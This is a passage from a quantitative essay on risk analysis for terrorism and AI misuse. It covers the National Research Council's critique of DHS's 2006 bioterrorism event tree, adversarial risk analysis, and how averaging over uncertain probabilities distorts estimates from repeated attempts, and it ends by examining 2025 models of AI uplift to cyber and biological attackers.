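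min over *d*, max over *a*, min over *m* of [damage(*d*, *a*) − mitigation(*d*, *a*, *m*)].

The last two columns of the two-route table differ in that the final column takes the maximum over *a* before the defender compares the rows. The model also lets the attacker divide effort among several attacks, so the calculation produces the choice probabilities as a mixed strategy. One finding was that better defences force attackers to spread their efforts over more alternatives, which may give the authorities more opportunities to detect them.

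The model also shows when a defender should keep a capability secret. Suppose an attack by route A would do 50 units of harm and an attack by route B would do 40, and the defender has a hidden response that would cut the harm on A to 20. An attacker who doesn't know about the response takes A and does 20 units of harm, while one who knows takes B and does 40. If the response cut the harm on A only to 45, the attacker would take A either way and secrecy would gain nothing. In general, a response is worth hiding if knowing about it would change which route the attacker prefers.

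The third proposal, a game model, allows for ignorance about the stakes. Analysts draw many possible sets of payoffs for the two sides, solve the game for each set, and count how often each decision is best. In a simplified version with only the two routes and no defender, suppose that harm on A is equally likely to be anything from 60 to 140, while harm on B is known to be 80. A is the attacker's better choice in 75% of the draws and B in the other 25%. An analyst who used only the average harm on A, which is 100, would miss the threat from B. The method keeps a form of the layered uncertainty that the committee wanted to remove from the event tree, but applies it to the payoffs instead of the branch probabilities.

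The committee wrote that perhaps none of the three was adequate alone, that unforeseen difficulties were possible, and that nobody yet knew how long the game model would take to run on problems of realistic size. The game model also could not yet choose among portfolios of defences.

### Adversarial risk analysis

Game models usually assume that each side knows the other's aims and probabilities, and knows that the other side knows its own. Economists call this common knowledge. The assumption is hard to defend when the two sides are a government and a clandestine group. In 2009 David Rios Insua, Jesus Rios and David Banks, who was a member of the committee, proposed adversarial risk analysis, a method that does not require it. *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* (2019) describes the method as a hybrid of game theory and risk analysis.

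The defender is an ordinary decision maker who needs one difficult input, the probability that the attacker will choose *a* after seeing defence *d*. To get it, the defender models the attacker's own decision. The attacker would choose the action with the highest value of

Σ p(outcome | *a*, *d*) × u(*a*, outcome),

where p is the attacker's probability and u the attacker's utility. The defender knows neither, so analysts describe their ignorance of both with distributions, draw many possible attackers, and find the best action for each. The share of attackers who choose *a* is the choice probability. Analysts repeat the calculation for every defence they are considering.

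Suppose the defender of the two routes thinks there are three possible attackers. All three understand that defending a route halves an attack's chance of success there.

| Attacker | Probability | No defence | A defended | B defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the most harm and judges both routes correctly | 50% | A | B | A |
| Wants the most harm but believes that B succeeds 70% of the time | 30% | B | B | A |
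| Will use only A | 20% | A | A | A |
| Resulting chance that the attacker takes A | | 70% | 20% | 100% |
| Expected harm | | 47 | 37 | 50 |

With no defence, the method gives the same 70% that the experts supplied. It also gives the new probabilities after each defence, which the experts' figure could not. Defending A reduces expected harm by 10 units, but defending B increases it, because the mistaken attackers switch to the route that does more harm. The analyst with fixed probabilities would have predicted that defending B would cut expected harm from 47 to 41.

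The calculation is this simple because the attacker sees the defence before acting. If both sides choose in secret, the attacker has to guess what the defender will do, which depends on what the defender expects of the attacker, and so on. Analysts then have to decide how many steps of this reasoning to assume the attacker follows.

Adversarial risk analysis still depends on expert judgement, because somebody has to supply the probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. But a new defence doesn't change these probabilities, since a group's aims and beliefs change less readily than its choice of route. The model also represents the defender's ignorance of the attacker explicitly, so intelligence about the attacker's aims could be used to revise the probabilities.

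### Replies from DHS and its advisers

DHS denied that the 2006 assessment had ignored the attacker's intelligence. It said that the intelligence analysts who supplied the probabilities had discussed terrorists' objectives and decisions and considered the likely consequences of each choice. According to DHS, Parnell and Brown pressed the point at a meeting in February 2007, and Pollock, a fellow committee member, defended the department. He reportedly said that an analyst could well have combined all this into one overall probability. DHS complained that the final report did not mention his view.

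Pollock's point holds for today's defences. An expert who thinks through the attacker's position can give the right probability for them, just as the 70% was right for the undefended routes. But that probability is no longer right when the defences change.

Barry Ezell, an army analyst, and Detlof von Winterfeldt, who directed a centre for terrorism risk research at the University of Southern California, answered this in a technical note that DHS commissioned and attached to its reply. They proposed to start from current defences and knowledge of terrorists' motives and capabilities, and to assess probabilities conditional on that baseline. All probabilities depend on what the assessor knows, they argued, so terrorism was not fundamentally different from natural hazards in this respect. When officials considered a new defence, analysts would have to assess the probabilities again. Ezell and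 von Winterfeldt (2009) also replied to Parnell and colleagues' commentary in the same journal, with *Probabilistic risk analysis and bioterrorism risk*.

This procedure avoids the mistake in the two-route example. Experts asked again after A is defended would say 20% instead of 70%, and the analyst would get the correct 37. But the procedure can require too many questions. The 2006 tree had 896 probabilities for the choice of agent alone, so ten candidate defences would require 8,960 new ones, and covering every combination of the ten would require more than 900,000. Asking again is practical for a ranking under present conditions, which is what DHS's customers had requested, but much less practical for choosing among many possible investments.

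Brown and Cox quoted the claim that there was no fundamental difference, from a later article by Ezell, von Winterfeldt and others, and rejected it. They objected that an attacker acts on information that even a well-calibrated expert on the defender's side may lack. However, their example shows only that the expert has to think about what the attacker might learn, not that the defender can't assign a probability to the attacker's choice. If the defender knows that the attacker can research plan B, the correct probability of an attack with B is 60%, and a careful expert could give that answer. Brown and Cox themselves accepted that decision trees or game trees could represent what the attacker might learn. Their case for robust optimization is strongest when the defender has no idea what the attacker can find out.

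They also cited Philip Tetlock's research on political forecasting as evidence that experts predict the actions of foreign leaders and combatants slightly worse than random guessing. If so, the committee's models have the same weakness, because they would rely on experts to estimate the attackers' aims and resources.

Ezell and von Winterfeldt also polled seven specialists in risk and decision analysis. John Garrick, Ralph Keeney, Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, Robin Keller and Henry Willis agreed that probabilistic risk analysis and event trees were useful for terrorism. Vicki Bier and Yacov Haimes had reservations about using only these methods, but wanted to supplement them rather than replace them. DHS took the poll as evidence that the committee had presented a debatable opinion as settled.

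The poll is weak evidence against the committee. DHS commissioned it, the published letter summarizes the answers without quoting them, and the seven respondents were asked about the method in general because some might not have known the 2006 assessment. Ezell and von Winterfeldt also defined probabilistic risk analysis broadly enough to include decision trees, which covers the first of the committee's models. The committee had recommended new models "in addition to using event trees". Both sides wanted to keep using probabilities, but they disagreed about whether officials should rely on the 2006 tree until something better was ready, which the poll did not cover.

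DHS's best objection was to the assumption, in the committee's decision-tree and three-level models, that the attacker chooses whatever would do the most damage according to the defender's own calculations. The US government had spent a decade building models of these consequences and still could not always predict them, and DHS doubted that terrorists would do better. The models would need to use the consequences that terrorists *expect*, which are much harder to find out. DHS added that terrorists' objectives are complex and hard to turn into a number.

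The National Research Council committee gave a partial answer, which was that if the attacker has some aim other than maximising deaths while the defender tries to limit them, the result can only be better for the defender than the three-level model predicts. This is correct for any given defence, since no attack can do more harm than the most harmful one. The committee called the model very conservative and considered such caution good management.

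But a defence that is best against the worst attacker may be a poor one against the real attacker. Suppose the attacker wrongly believes that route A is hopeless and will always use route B. The division that makes the two routes equal leaves 33.3 units of expected harm, while spending everything on defending B would leave 20. Officials who know something about the attacker's beliefs may not want to accept the extra 13.3 units in order to protect against the worst case.

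Adversarial risk analysis answers DHS's objection directly, because it models each possible attacker as acting on the attacker's own beliefs. But it needs information that DHS said did not exist. The committee had declared the sources and reliability of data outside the scope of its review. In its public statement on the review, *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report*, DHS committed to adopting all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in later assessments. That left DHS to decide whether models that depend on terrorists' beliefs were actionable.

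## When averaging changes the answer: repeated attempts and shared unknowns

We should give the invented attackers in cases A and B the same odds of success on a single attempt, but different odds over ten attempts. The chance of success per attempt is 10% in case A and either 0.1% or 19.9% in case B. Whichever value is true applies to all ten attempts, perhaps because one attacker keeps using the same method against defences that do not change.

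The expected number of successes is 1 in both cases. In case A it is 10 × 0.1. In case B it is either 0.01 or 1.99, which average to 1. For other questions about the ten attempts, the analyst has to work out the answer for each possible chance of success *p* and then average the answers. For a fixed *p*, the probability of exactly *k* successes is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of ten, times *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁻ᵏ. The probability of no success is 0.9¹⁰ = 34.9% in case A. In case B it is the average of 0.999¹⁰ = 99.0% and 0.801¹⁰ = 10.9%, which is 54.9%.

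| Successes in ten attempts | Case A (10%) | Chance is 0.1% | Chance is 19.9% | Case B (average of the two) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.9% | 99.0% | 10.9% | 54.9% |
| One | 38.7% | 1.0% | 27.0% | 14.0% |
| Two | 19.4% | 0.0% | 30.2% | 15.1% |
| Three or more | 7.0% | 0.0% | 31.9% | 16.0% |
| At least one | 65.1% | 1.0% | 89.1% | 45.1% |

Not knowing the true chance of success per attempt lowers the estimated probability of at least one success by 20 percentage points and more than doubles that of three or more. If the true chance is 0.1% instead of 10%, the probability of at least one success falls by 64 points, but if it is 19.9%, that probability rises by only 24, because it was already high. The probability of three or more successes is low when the true chance is 10%, so it can fall by only 7 points, but it rises by 25 if the true chance is 19.9%.

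Taking the attempts one at a time gives the same result. In case B, every failure is evidence for the low value, so the chance of success is 8.9% on the second attempt after one failure and 2.5% on the tenth after nine failures. Each success makes further successes more likely, so they come in clusters. In case A, the chance stays at 10% throughout.

Ignorance can make several successes less likely. With 50 attempts, the expected number of successes is 5 in both cases, but the chance of three or more is 88.8% in case A and 49.9% in case B. Ignorance makes both very high and very low totals more likely, so it raises the chance of exceeding a level well above the expected total and lowers the chance of exceeding a level well below it.

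Howard's argument for using the mean applies to a single occurrence. He noted that the probability of *r* occurrences in *n* trials depends on the first *n* moments of the distribution over the unknown chance *p*, meaning the averages of *p*, *p*² and so on up to *p*ⁿ. The mean is only the first of these. Ten attempts can therefore require ten numbers about the experts' beliefs, and a model that keeps only the mean omits nine of them.

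The effect on a decision depends on how deaths increase with the number of successful attacks. If every success kills 1,000 people, the expected number of deaths is 1,000 in both cases. But suppose that hospitals can cope with two successful attacks and are overwhelmed by the third, which adds 10,000 deaths. The expected number is 1,702 in case A and 2,596 in case B, so an analyst who used 10% for every attempt would understate the harm in case B by about a third. If instead the first success did all the damage, the same analyst would overstate the harm in case B.

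### When attempts share an unknown

The difference between the cases depends on the ten attempts having the same unknown chance. Myers (1993), in *The Need for Second-order Probability Distributions Under Repeated Trials with Nonlinear Utilities*, simulated repeated trials with and without a shared chance. A language program applies a rule 100 times and scores +1 for each success and −1 for each failure. The rule's chance of success is either 25% or 75%, with equal probability. When the simulation drew the chance afresh before every trial, 10,000 runs gave the same distribution of scores as a rule known to succeed half the time. When it drew the chance once per run, the scores formed two separate groups, around −50 and +50. The average score was zero in both simulations.

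Cheeseman had claimed in an earlier paper that a single probability and a full distribution always lead to the same decision. Myers accepted this for one trial, and for repeated trials if value is proportional to the total score. He rejected it for repeated trials in which the outcome has a nonlinear value or can be catastrophic. He added that someone who keeps trying until something works is making repeated trials, even though the result happens only once. Such an attacker needs 10 attempts on average in case A. In case B, the average is either about 5 or 1,000, and the mean of those is about 503.

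A chance of success that changes with every trial can be realistic for attacks, although Myers dismissed the idea as unrealistic. If ten unrelated groups each make one attempt, and half of such groups are skilled and half are not, each attempt has its own chance of success. The variation between groups is then part of the randomness, and case A applies. If nobody knows whether a defence that all ten groups face works at all, the attempts share an unknown, and case B applies. Real attackers probably differ in skill and also face the same defences, so an analyst has to separate the unknowns that affect only one attempt from those that affect all of them.

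In a nested simulation, a shared unknown should be drawn in the outer loop. An analyst who redraws it for each attempt inadvertently turns case B into case A. One of the simulations that Wilson and Pollock ran for the committee drew new branch probabilities for each of a million attacks. That is correct for the harm from one attack, but if they had grouped those attacks into tens to get yearly totals, the totals would not have reflected the experts' ignorance of the probabilities.

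### Randomness averages out and ignorance does not

The variance of a total splits into two parts. If S is the number of successes in *n* attempts, then

Var(S) = E[Var(S | *p*)] + Var(E[S | *p*]).

The average randomness is the variance that would remain if someone revealed *p*, averaged over its possible values. To this the formula adds the variance of the mean, which measures how far the expected number of successes moves as *p* changes. For *n* attempts the sum becomes

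Var(S) = *n* E[*p*(1 − *p*)] + *n*² Var(*p*).

In case B, E[*p*(1 − *p*)] is 0.0802 and Var(*p*) is 0.0098. In case A, the variance of *p* is zero.

| Attempts | Variance from randomness (B) | Variance from ignorance (B) | Ignorance's share (B) | Standard deviation of the success rate, A | Standard deviation of the success rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 11% | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 55% | 9.5% | 13.3% |
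| 100 | 8.0 | 98 | 92% | 3.0% | 10.3% |
| 1,000 | 80 | 9,801 | 99% | 0.9% | 9.9% |

The part due to randomness grows in proportion to the number of attempts, while the part due to ignorance grows with the square of that number. The last two columns concern the fraction of attempts that succeed. In case A, that fraction gets closer to 10% as the number of attempts increases. In case B, its standard deviation never falls below 9.9 percentage points, because the fraction approaches either 0.1% or 19.9%.

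DHS faced a version of this problem in 2008, when it was considering how to model several simultaneous attacks. If Y is the harm from one attack, multiplying Y by N gives a variance of N² Var(Y), whereas adding up N independent attacks gives N Var(Y). DHS told the committee that it had not yet decided how to avoid inflating the variance. If the attacks share an unknown, neither formula is right. The variance is then N Var(Y) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ], where ρ is the correlation between any two attacks. In case B, ρ is 0.109 for successes, so the number of successes in ten attempts has a variance of 1.78. Treating the attempts as independent gives 0.9, and multiplying the result of one attempt by ten gives 9.

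A Poisson count behaves in the same way. It describes the number of events in a period when there are very many opportunities and each has a tiny chance, which is how the National Research Council committee interpreted the rate of attack in the first stage of the 2006 event tree. If the rate is known, the variance of the count equals its mean. If the rate R is unknown, the variance over *t* years is

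Var(count) = *t* E(R) + *t*² Var(R).

Suppose that in one case successful attacks happen at a known rate of one a year. In a second case the rate is unknown, and is equally likely to be 0.01 or 1.99 a year. The chance of at least one success in a single year is 63.2% in the first case and 43.7% in the second. The chance of three or more is 8.0% in the first case and 16.0% in the second.

Over five years, the expected number of successes is 5 in both cases, but the variance is 5 with the known rate and 29.5 with the unknown one. The chance of five years without a success is 0.7% with the known rate and 47.6% with the unknown one. DHS described the 2006 assessment as covering conditions from 2006 to 2010, with risk averaged over one year. An official planning for the whole period could not have worked out the chance of five years without a success, or of a very bad five years, from a one-year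 average.

### A shared unknown inside one attack

A single attack can also contain repetition. Suppose an attacker must pass two steps, and the chance of passing each is either 0.1% or 19.9%, as in case B. If one unknown, such as the attacker's skill or the help available from an AI system, sets both chances, the probability of passing both steps is the average of 0.001² and 0.199², or 1.98%. An analyst who multiplies the two means gets 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, about half the true figure. The committee's proof for a single incident still holds, but it uses the mean probability of the whole scenario, which is 1.98% here.

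The error grows with the number of steps that depend on the same unknown.

| Steps sharing the unknown | Product of the means | Correct probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| 2 | 1% | 1.98% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.39% | 3.9 |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.016% | 15.6 |

For two steps with the same unknown chance of success, the ratio of the risk to the product of the means is 1 + (standard deviation / mean)². It is therefore large only when the experts are very unsure of a small probability. If the shared chance is equally likely to be 45% or 55%, multiplying the means understates the risk by about 1%. If it is equally likely to be 20% or 60%, multiplying the means understates the risk by 20%.

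A shared unknown has the opposite effect when the steps are alternatives. If the attack works as soon as either of two routes succeeds, its probability of success is 19% when the unknowns are independent and 18% when they are the same. The probability in the ten-attempt example drops from 65.1% to 45.1% for the same reason, since the attempts are ten alternative ways to succeed once.

Reactor analysts call this effect "state-of-knowledge correlation". Engineers usually estimate one failure rate for all valves of a given design, so if that rate is wrong, it is wrong for every valve. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) covers the effect in its guidance on meeting the US standard for reactor risk assessments. *Uncertainty analysis in fault tree models with dependent basic events* distinguishes this correlation from "objective" dependence, in which one event makes another more likely.

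The two kinds of dependence allow different ranges for the combined chance. If two steps each have a 10% chance and an analyst knows nothing about how the events are connected, the chance of passing both can be anything from zero to 10%. These limits are called Fréchet bounds. If the analyst knows that the events are connected only through the experts' ignorance in case B, the range is much narrower, from 0.02% when one chance is high whenever the other is low to 1.98% when they are high together. Both ranges include other values besides the 1% that comes from multiplying the means, so an analyst who has not asked how the unknowns are related has no good reason to report 1% alone.

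### The multiple-attack feature of the 2006 assessment

The sixteenth stage of the 2006 event tree, where each further attack by a successful group succeeds with probability λ, is a real case of repeated attempts. Three formulas for the expected number of successful attacks appeared during the review:

- f₁ = 1 + λ/(1 + λ)², in the 2006 report
- f₂ = 1 + λ/(1 − λ)², in an example that Battelle supplied in March 2007
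- f₃ = 1/(1 − λ), the committee's correction

| Chance that each further attack succeeds | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ (correct) | f₂ divided by f₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 1.23 | 3.89 | 2.27 | 1.7 |
| 0.64 | 1.24 | 5.94 | 2.78 | 2.1 |
| 0.9 | 1.25 | 91 | 10 | 9.1 |

The committee spotted the first error during a visit to Battelle in October 2006. If λ is 1, nobody ever stops the group, so the expected number of attacks should be infinite, but f₁ gives 1.25. DHS answered that f₁ was a typing error that no calculation had used. This is plausible, because changing one plus sign in f₁ to a minus gives f₂. DHS admitted that it had used f₂ and that f₂ was wrong. The correct derivation multiplies each possible number of further attacks by its probability and adds the results. Leaving out the factor (1 − λ) for the attack that finally fails gives f₂.

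The committee wrote that the two formulas were wrong by an order of magnitude in opposite directions. That is true at λ = 0.9, but the committee noted that it chose this value for illustration and did not claim that it occurred in the assessment. Using its own mean values of λ, DHS calculated that the overstatement was a factor of 2.14 for agents produced in the United States (λ = 0.64) and 1.71 for those produced abroad (λ = 0.56).

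DHS's calculation averaged over the experts' uncertainty about λ too early. Because f₂ rises much faster than f₃ as λ approaches 1, calculating the overstatement at the mean λ gives too low a figure. If λ were equally likely to be 0.54 or 0.74, f₂ would average 7.7 and f₃ would average 3.0, a factor of 2.6. If it were equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.88, the factor would be 6.4. DHS never published the actual spread of the experts' estimates, so "approximately 2" can serve only as a lower estimate of the error in absolute risk.

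DHS's main defence was that normalization had cancelled the error in the published results because every agent had the same interdiction probabilities, but by its own account λ depended on where the group produced the agent. An agent made only in the United States would have looked 25% too dangerous relative to one made only abroad. In the tree, whether a group attacked repeatedly could also depend on its type, and f₂ did not inflate the risk from groups that stopped after one attack. The error therefore cancelled exactly only if every agent had the same mix of groups and production sites. Differences of this size are small on a logarithmic chart, and DHS was probably right not to expect the ranking to change, but its claim in the main reply that the error had no impact at all was too strong.

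Correcting the formula would have fixed the mean but not the distribution. Washburn pointed out that the total harm from several independent attacks is a convolution, which combines every possible outcome of one attack with every possible outcome of the others to give the distribution of their sum. Suppose each attack kills exactly 1,000 people and λ is 0.64. Multiplying the harm by the expected number of attacks gives a single figure of 2,778 deaths. But there is a 36% chance that the group succeeds only once, and a 0.64⁵ = 10.7% chance that it succeeds at least six times and kills 6,000 or more. If λ is instead equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.88, its mean is still 0.64, but the chance of at least six successes rises to 26.9%.

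DHS agreed that a convolution was correct for total harm, but said it had not been calculating a total. It had used the multiplier to increase the frequency of attacks and kept the harm of each one separate, so its risk curves gave the rate of individual attacks above each level of harm. With the invented figures, DHS's curve would stop at 1,000 deaths. This definition is consistent and gives the right mean, but it is less useful to an official deciding how much medicine to stockpile, because six attacks by one group would all draw on the same stockpile.

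The committee also objected to giving every further attack the same chance of success. It expected any detected attack, even a foiled one, to change all the probabilities in the tree and the rate at which new attacks begin, so DHS would have to re-estimate the key parameters and repeat the assessment. DHS replied that the model had allowed for tighter security by multiplying the chance of escaping by 0.9 at each of three interdiction stages for further attacks, which lowered their chance of success to about 0.7 of its original value.

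That adjustment covers how the authorities respond to an attack but not what they learn from it. In case A, tighter security after a successful attack lowers the chance that the next attack succeeds from 10% to 7%. In case B, the success is also evidence that the true chance is higher than estimated, so the estimate rises to 13.9% even with the tighter security.

A calculation that keeps λ fixed within each of the 500 trees and averages at the end accounts for this evidence, because the trees with a high λ produce more of the long series of attacks. The 2006 method could have done this with the right formula, but not if λ were replaced with its mean, as the committee's advice on branch probabilities would suggest. The committee avoided the conflict by also recommending that DHS delete the stages for the frequency of attacks and for repeated attacks. For 2008, DHS kept repeated attacks but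 asked intelligence analysts directly for the number of successes, so it no longer needed a formula in λ.

### When averaging first is safe

Averaging at the end is correct in all of these examples. The averaged distribution of the *total* harm is still enough for a final choice about the whole series of attacks, as decision analysts maintain. The errors come from averaging the parameters before calculating the total. An analyst can safely do that if all of the following are true:

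- The result concerns one incident, or only the expected total of a fixed number of attempts whose harms simply add up.
- No unknown probability enters the calculation of any scenario more than once.
- The unknowns at different steps are independent, or the experts have given each probability on the assumption that the attacker passed the earlier steps.
- The unknown probabilities are unrelated to the unknowns in the harm models.
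- Nobody will learn about the unknowns and change course between one attempt and the next.

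## How current AI misuse risk models treat the two uncertainties

AI companies test whether their systems can help people do dangerous things, but a test score does not show how much harm to expect. In 2025 several groups began to convert these scores into risk estimates, using much the same methods as the 2006 assessment. They add uplift, the factor by which access to an AI system raises an attacker's chance of success.

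### How the models arrive at their numbers

The most detailed models come from SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyber attack. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage in dollars from a success. The chance of success is itself the product of the chances of succeeding at each step of the attack.

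The team first estimated a baseline without useful AI from incident reports and crime statistics. To account for AI, they ranked the problems in public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, by difficulty. They asked experts to imagine an AI system that could solve every problem up to a certain difficulty, and to estimate each factor for attackers who had that system. For every estimate, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. The experts discussed their answers and then revised them.

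A single model required 50 such estimates from each expert. The team approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, nine of whom agreed, and used their estimates for one model, of ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other models, the team prompted a language model to answer as five different specialists, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

The main results are ratios to the baseline. In seven of the nine scenarios, the expected annual loss was higher with the best AI systems of October 2025 than without AI. Murray and colleagues advised against using the exact numbers for decisions and said they had published them so experts could pinpoint their disagreements.

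In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) modelled one scenario for GovAI, a non-profit research organisation, in which a person acting alone or a very small group deliberately starts an epidemic. The model multiplies the number of people with the education and money to try by the share who could do the laboratory work, the share of those who could also succeed outside a laboratory, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, and the number of deaths. Righetti drew these values from historical cases, comparisons with other activities, interviews and a survey. If AI systems become good coaches for both the laboratory work and the planning, and nobody adds safeguards, the estimated annual probability of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% (90% interval 0.02% to 1.4%) to 1.0% (0.15% to 13%).

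The third approach estimates the overall risk without dividing it into steps. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), 46 specialists and 22 experienced forecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how various AI capabilities and safeguards would change that risk. According to the study's abstract, the median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI systems reached several hypothetical capabilities.

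The same questions about uncertainty get different answers from each approach.

| | Murray and colleagues | Righetti | Forecasting Research Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the published range covers | Ignorance about expected annual loss | Mainly ignorance about annual probability and expected deaths | Headline figures are single probabilities that include both uncertainties |
| Unknowns across attempts | One value for all attempts in a year | Results are for one year only | Left to each respondent |
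| Links between steps | Steps linked through the benchmark score and the choice of expert | Attackers split into three groups by education | No steps |
| Reaction to safeguards | Left out | Left out of the main estimate | Respondents judged scenarios with safeguards |
| Disagreement among experts | Part of the range | Median of the reviewers' answers | Median |

In a fourth method, from *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025), assessors choose a likelihood band and a severity level instead of stating a probability. As Murray and colleagues describe it, the method multiplies the probabilities that a capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that the misuse causes harm. The bands can span orders of magnitude, which prevents false precision. But a risk known to be 0.5% and a risk that is either 0.2% or 0.8% could fall in the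 same band, as cases A and B would.

### What the published ranges leave out

SaferAI's simulation has a single loop. Each pass draws one value for every factor and multiplies them to get an expected annual loss. In the method paper, Murray and colleagues wrote that all the randomness in the simulation "reflects epistemic uncertainty about parameters, not run-to-run outcome variability". The resulting range therefore shows the spread of an average, as the bars in the 2006 bioterrorism charts did. Murray and colleagues, unlike DHS, stated this plainly. They named the nested simulation as a possible extension and left it out to keep the first version simple and easy to interpret.

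How much this matters depends on how often the attacks succeed. Suppose the experts consider two yearly rates of success equally likely for each of two kinds of attack.

| | Frequent attacks | Rare attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Expected successes a year | 500 or 1,500 | 0.05 or 0.15 |
| Damage from each success | $1 million | $10 billion |
| Expected annual loss | $0.5 billion or $1.5 billion | $0.5 billion or $1.5 billion |
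| Chance of a year without loss | Practically zero | 91% |
| Ignorance's share of the variance in actual losses | 99.6% | 2.4% |

A chart of expected losses would show the same range for the frequent attacks and the rare ones. It would be a good guide to next year's losses from the frequent attacks, because the randomness averages out over a thousand successes, but a poor guide to losses from the rare attacks, which will probably be zero and otherwise at least $10 billion. SaferAI's nine scenarios run from phishing by amateurs to sabotage of large infrastructure by much more capable groups, so a single-loop simulation probably works much better for some of them than for others.

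The method paper presents its estimates as support for claims of the form "X% probability of more than $Y in annual damage". A simulation with one loop supports only the narrower claim that the *expected* annual damage has an X% probability of exceeding $Y. In the rare case above, the expected damage has a 50% probability of exceeding $1 billion, while the actual damage has a 9% probability of doing so. In the cyber report, Murray and colleagues conceded that decision makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds some amount.

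Murray and colleagues also expected their method to understate risks with extreme tails, and they recommended modelling extreme losses separately. An expert's range describes uncertainty about an average, and people find it hard to include rare, enormous losses when they estimate an average. Even if experts included them perfectly and the mean was right, the spread of outcomes would still be missing. Modelling extreme losses separately would address both problems.

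Righetti's ranges also mostly describe ignorance. Righetti estimates 2,000 deaths a year without AI help, with a 90% interval of 146 to 35,000. This is an average over many years, because every epidemic in the model kills at least 10,000 people. At the central estimate, more than 99.8% of years would have no deaths from the scenario. But the factor for deaths may mix the two uncertainties. Righetti draws on the record of natural pandemics, which vary greatly in severity. The range from 0.1 million to 10 million deaths therefore probably includes chance differences between epidemics as well as ignorance about the average one.

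Righetti's report calls 2,000 the "expected deaths", but this is evidently the median of the simulated values, since the summary chart marks the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. The values are spread so widely that the mean is much higher. The published percentiles roughly fit a lognormal curve, which is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, and the mean of such a curve would be about 8,000 deaths a year without AI and about 58,000 with it, compared with medians of 2,000 and 14,000.

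AI would then add about 50,000 expected deaths a year instead of 12,000. Righetti valued the 12,000 at roughly $100 billion, the threshold for severe harm in OpenAI's safety policy. An official who has to choose today needs the mean, for the reasons the committee and the decision analysts gave. The mean is well above that threshold, but it depends heavily on the upper end of the range, where the evidence is weakest. A reader needs both figures to see how much of the estimated risk comes from possibilities the experts consider unlikely.

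The Forecasting Research Institute's 0.3% and 1.5% are single probabilities of one event in one year, so each respondent's answer should average over everything they do not know. The committee that reviewed the 2006 assessment wanted numbers of this form. Such numbers suit a decision about 2028 that nobody can postpone, but they do not show whether one good experiment would change the respondents' minds.

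### Unknowns shared by several steps

SaferAI's simulation applies one value for the chance of success to every attempt in the year, which is the right way to treat an unknown that all the attempts share.

The steps within an attempt are harder to handle. The researchers told the simulated experts that the chance of passing a step varies with the attacker's skill and the target's defences, and asked them for the average. Skill affects every step, so multiplying the averages would understate the chance of passing all of them. Murray and colleagues therefore asked for the chance of passing each step given that the attacker had passed the previous one. They argued that this is the same as conditioning on all the earlier steps, since the attack fails if any step fails.

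Multiplying experts' estimates for each step gives the overall probability of success only if the experts picture an attacker who has passed every earlier step. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and pass each step with probability 80%, while the others pass each with probability 20%. From the third step on, an expert who considers only the step just before will underestimate how likely the remaining attackers are to be skilled.

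| Steps in the attack | Correct chance of success | Each step given only the one before | Averages multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26% | 23% | 12.5% |
| 7 | 10.5% | 4.9% | 0.8% |

Murray and colleagues' question removes most of the error even on this unfavourable reading. An expert who imagines an attacker deep inside a network will probably assume that the attacker also completed the earlier steps, and if so, the expert's answer is correct.

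Ignorance can also link the steps, because nobody knows how much a given benchmark score helps a real criminal, and if it helps more than expected at one step, it probably helps more at the others. SaferAI's models capture part of this link. Every factor depends on a benchmark score, and each pass of the simulation takes all its values from one expert, so an expert who expects AI to be very useful raises the estimates for every step together. Within one expert's answers, however, the simulation draws each step separately. Murray and colleagues mentioned ways to link the steps, such as adding the attacker's skill as a common cause, but left out the more advanced methods for simplicity.

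Suppose an expert thinks that AI either doubles the chance of success at each of three steps or does nothing, with equal probability. If the same answer holds for all three steps, the chance of passing them all rises by an average factor of (1 + 8) / 2 = 4.5, with a 50% probability of an eightfold rise. If the simulation draws the answer separately for each step, the average factor is 1.5³ ≈ 3.4 and the probability of an eightfold rise is 12.5%. Separate draws would therefore understate the average by a quarter and the probability of an eightfold rise by three quarters. For alternative routes to the same goal, which the models also treat as independent, separate draws would overstate the chance of success.

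Righetti accounts for attackers' skill by splitting the population into people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with other science degrees, and everyone else. The model multiplies the probabilities of the steps within each group and then adds the results, so highly educated attackers do better at several steps at once. Righetti defines the probability of success outside the laboratory as conditional on having the laboratory ability, so it can safely be multiplied by the probability of having that ability. Righetti expects persevering attackers to do better both in the laboratory and outside it, but the model uses perseverance only to estimate success in the laboratory.

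Righetti's model compares a world in which AI systems have crossed certain thresholds with one in which they have not, rather than averaging over AI's possible effects. It does so because the specialists interviewed thought that no single obstacle prevents such attacks and that removing several at once could multiply the risk. The model therefore applies the uplift at different steps together. The interval around the 1.0% excludes ignorance about whether AI systems will cross the thresholds, and the Forecasting Research Institute's 1.5% is conditional in the same way. An unconditional forecast would also need a separate estimate of the probability that AI systems will cross them.

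### Attackers and safeguards

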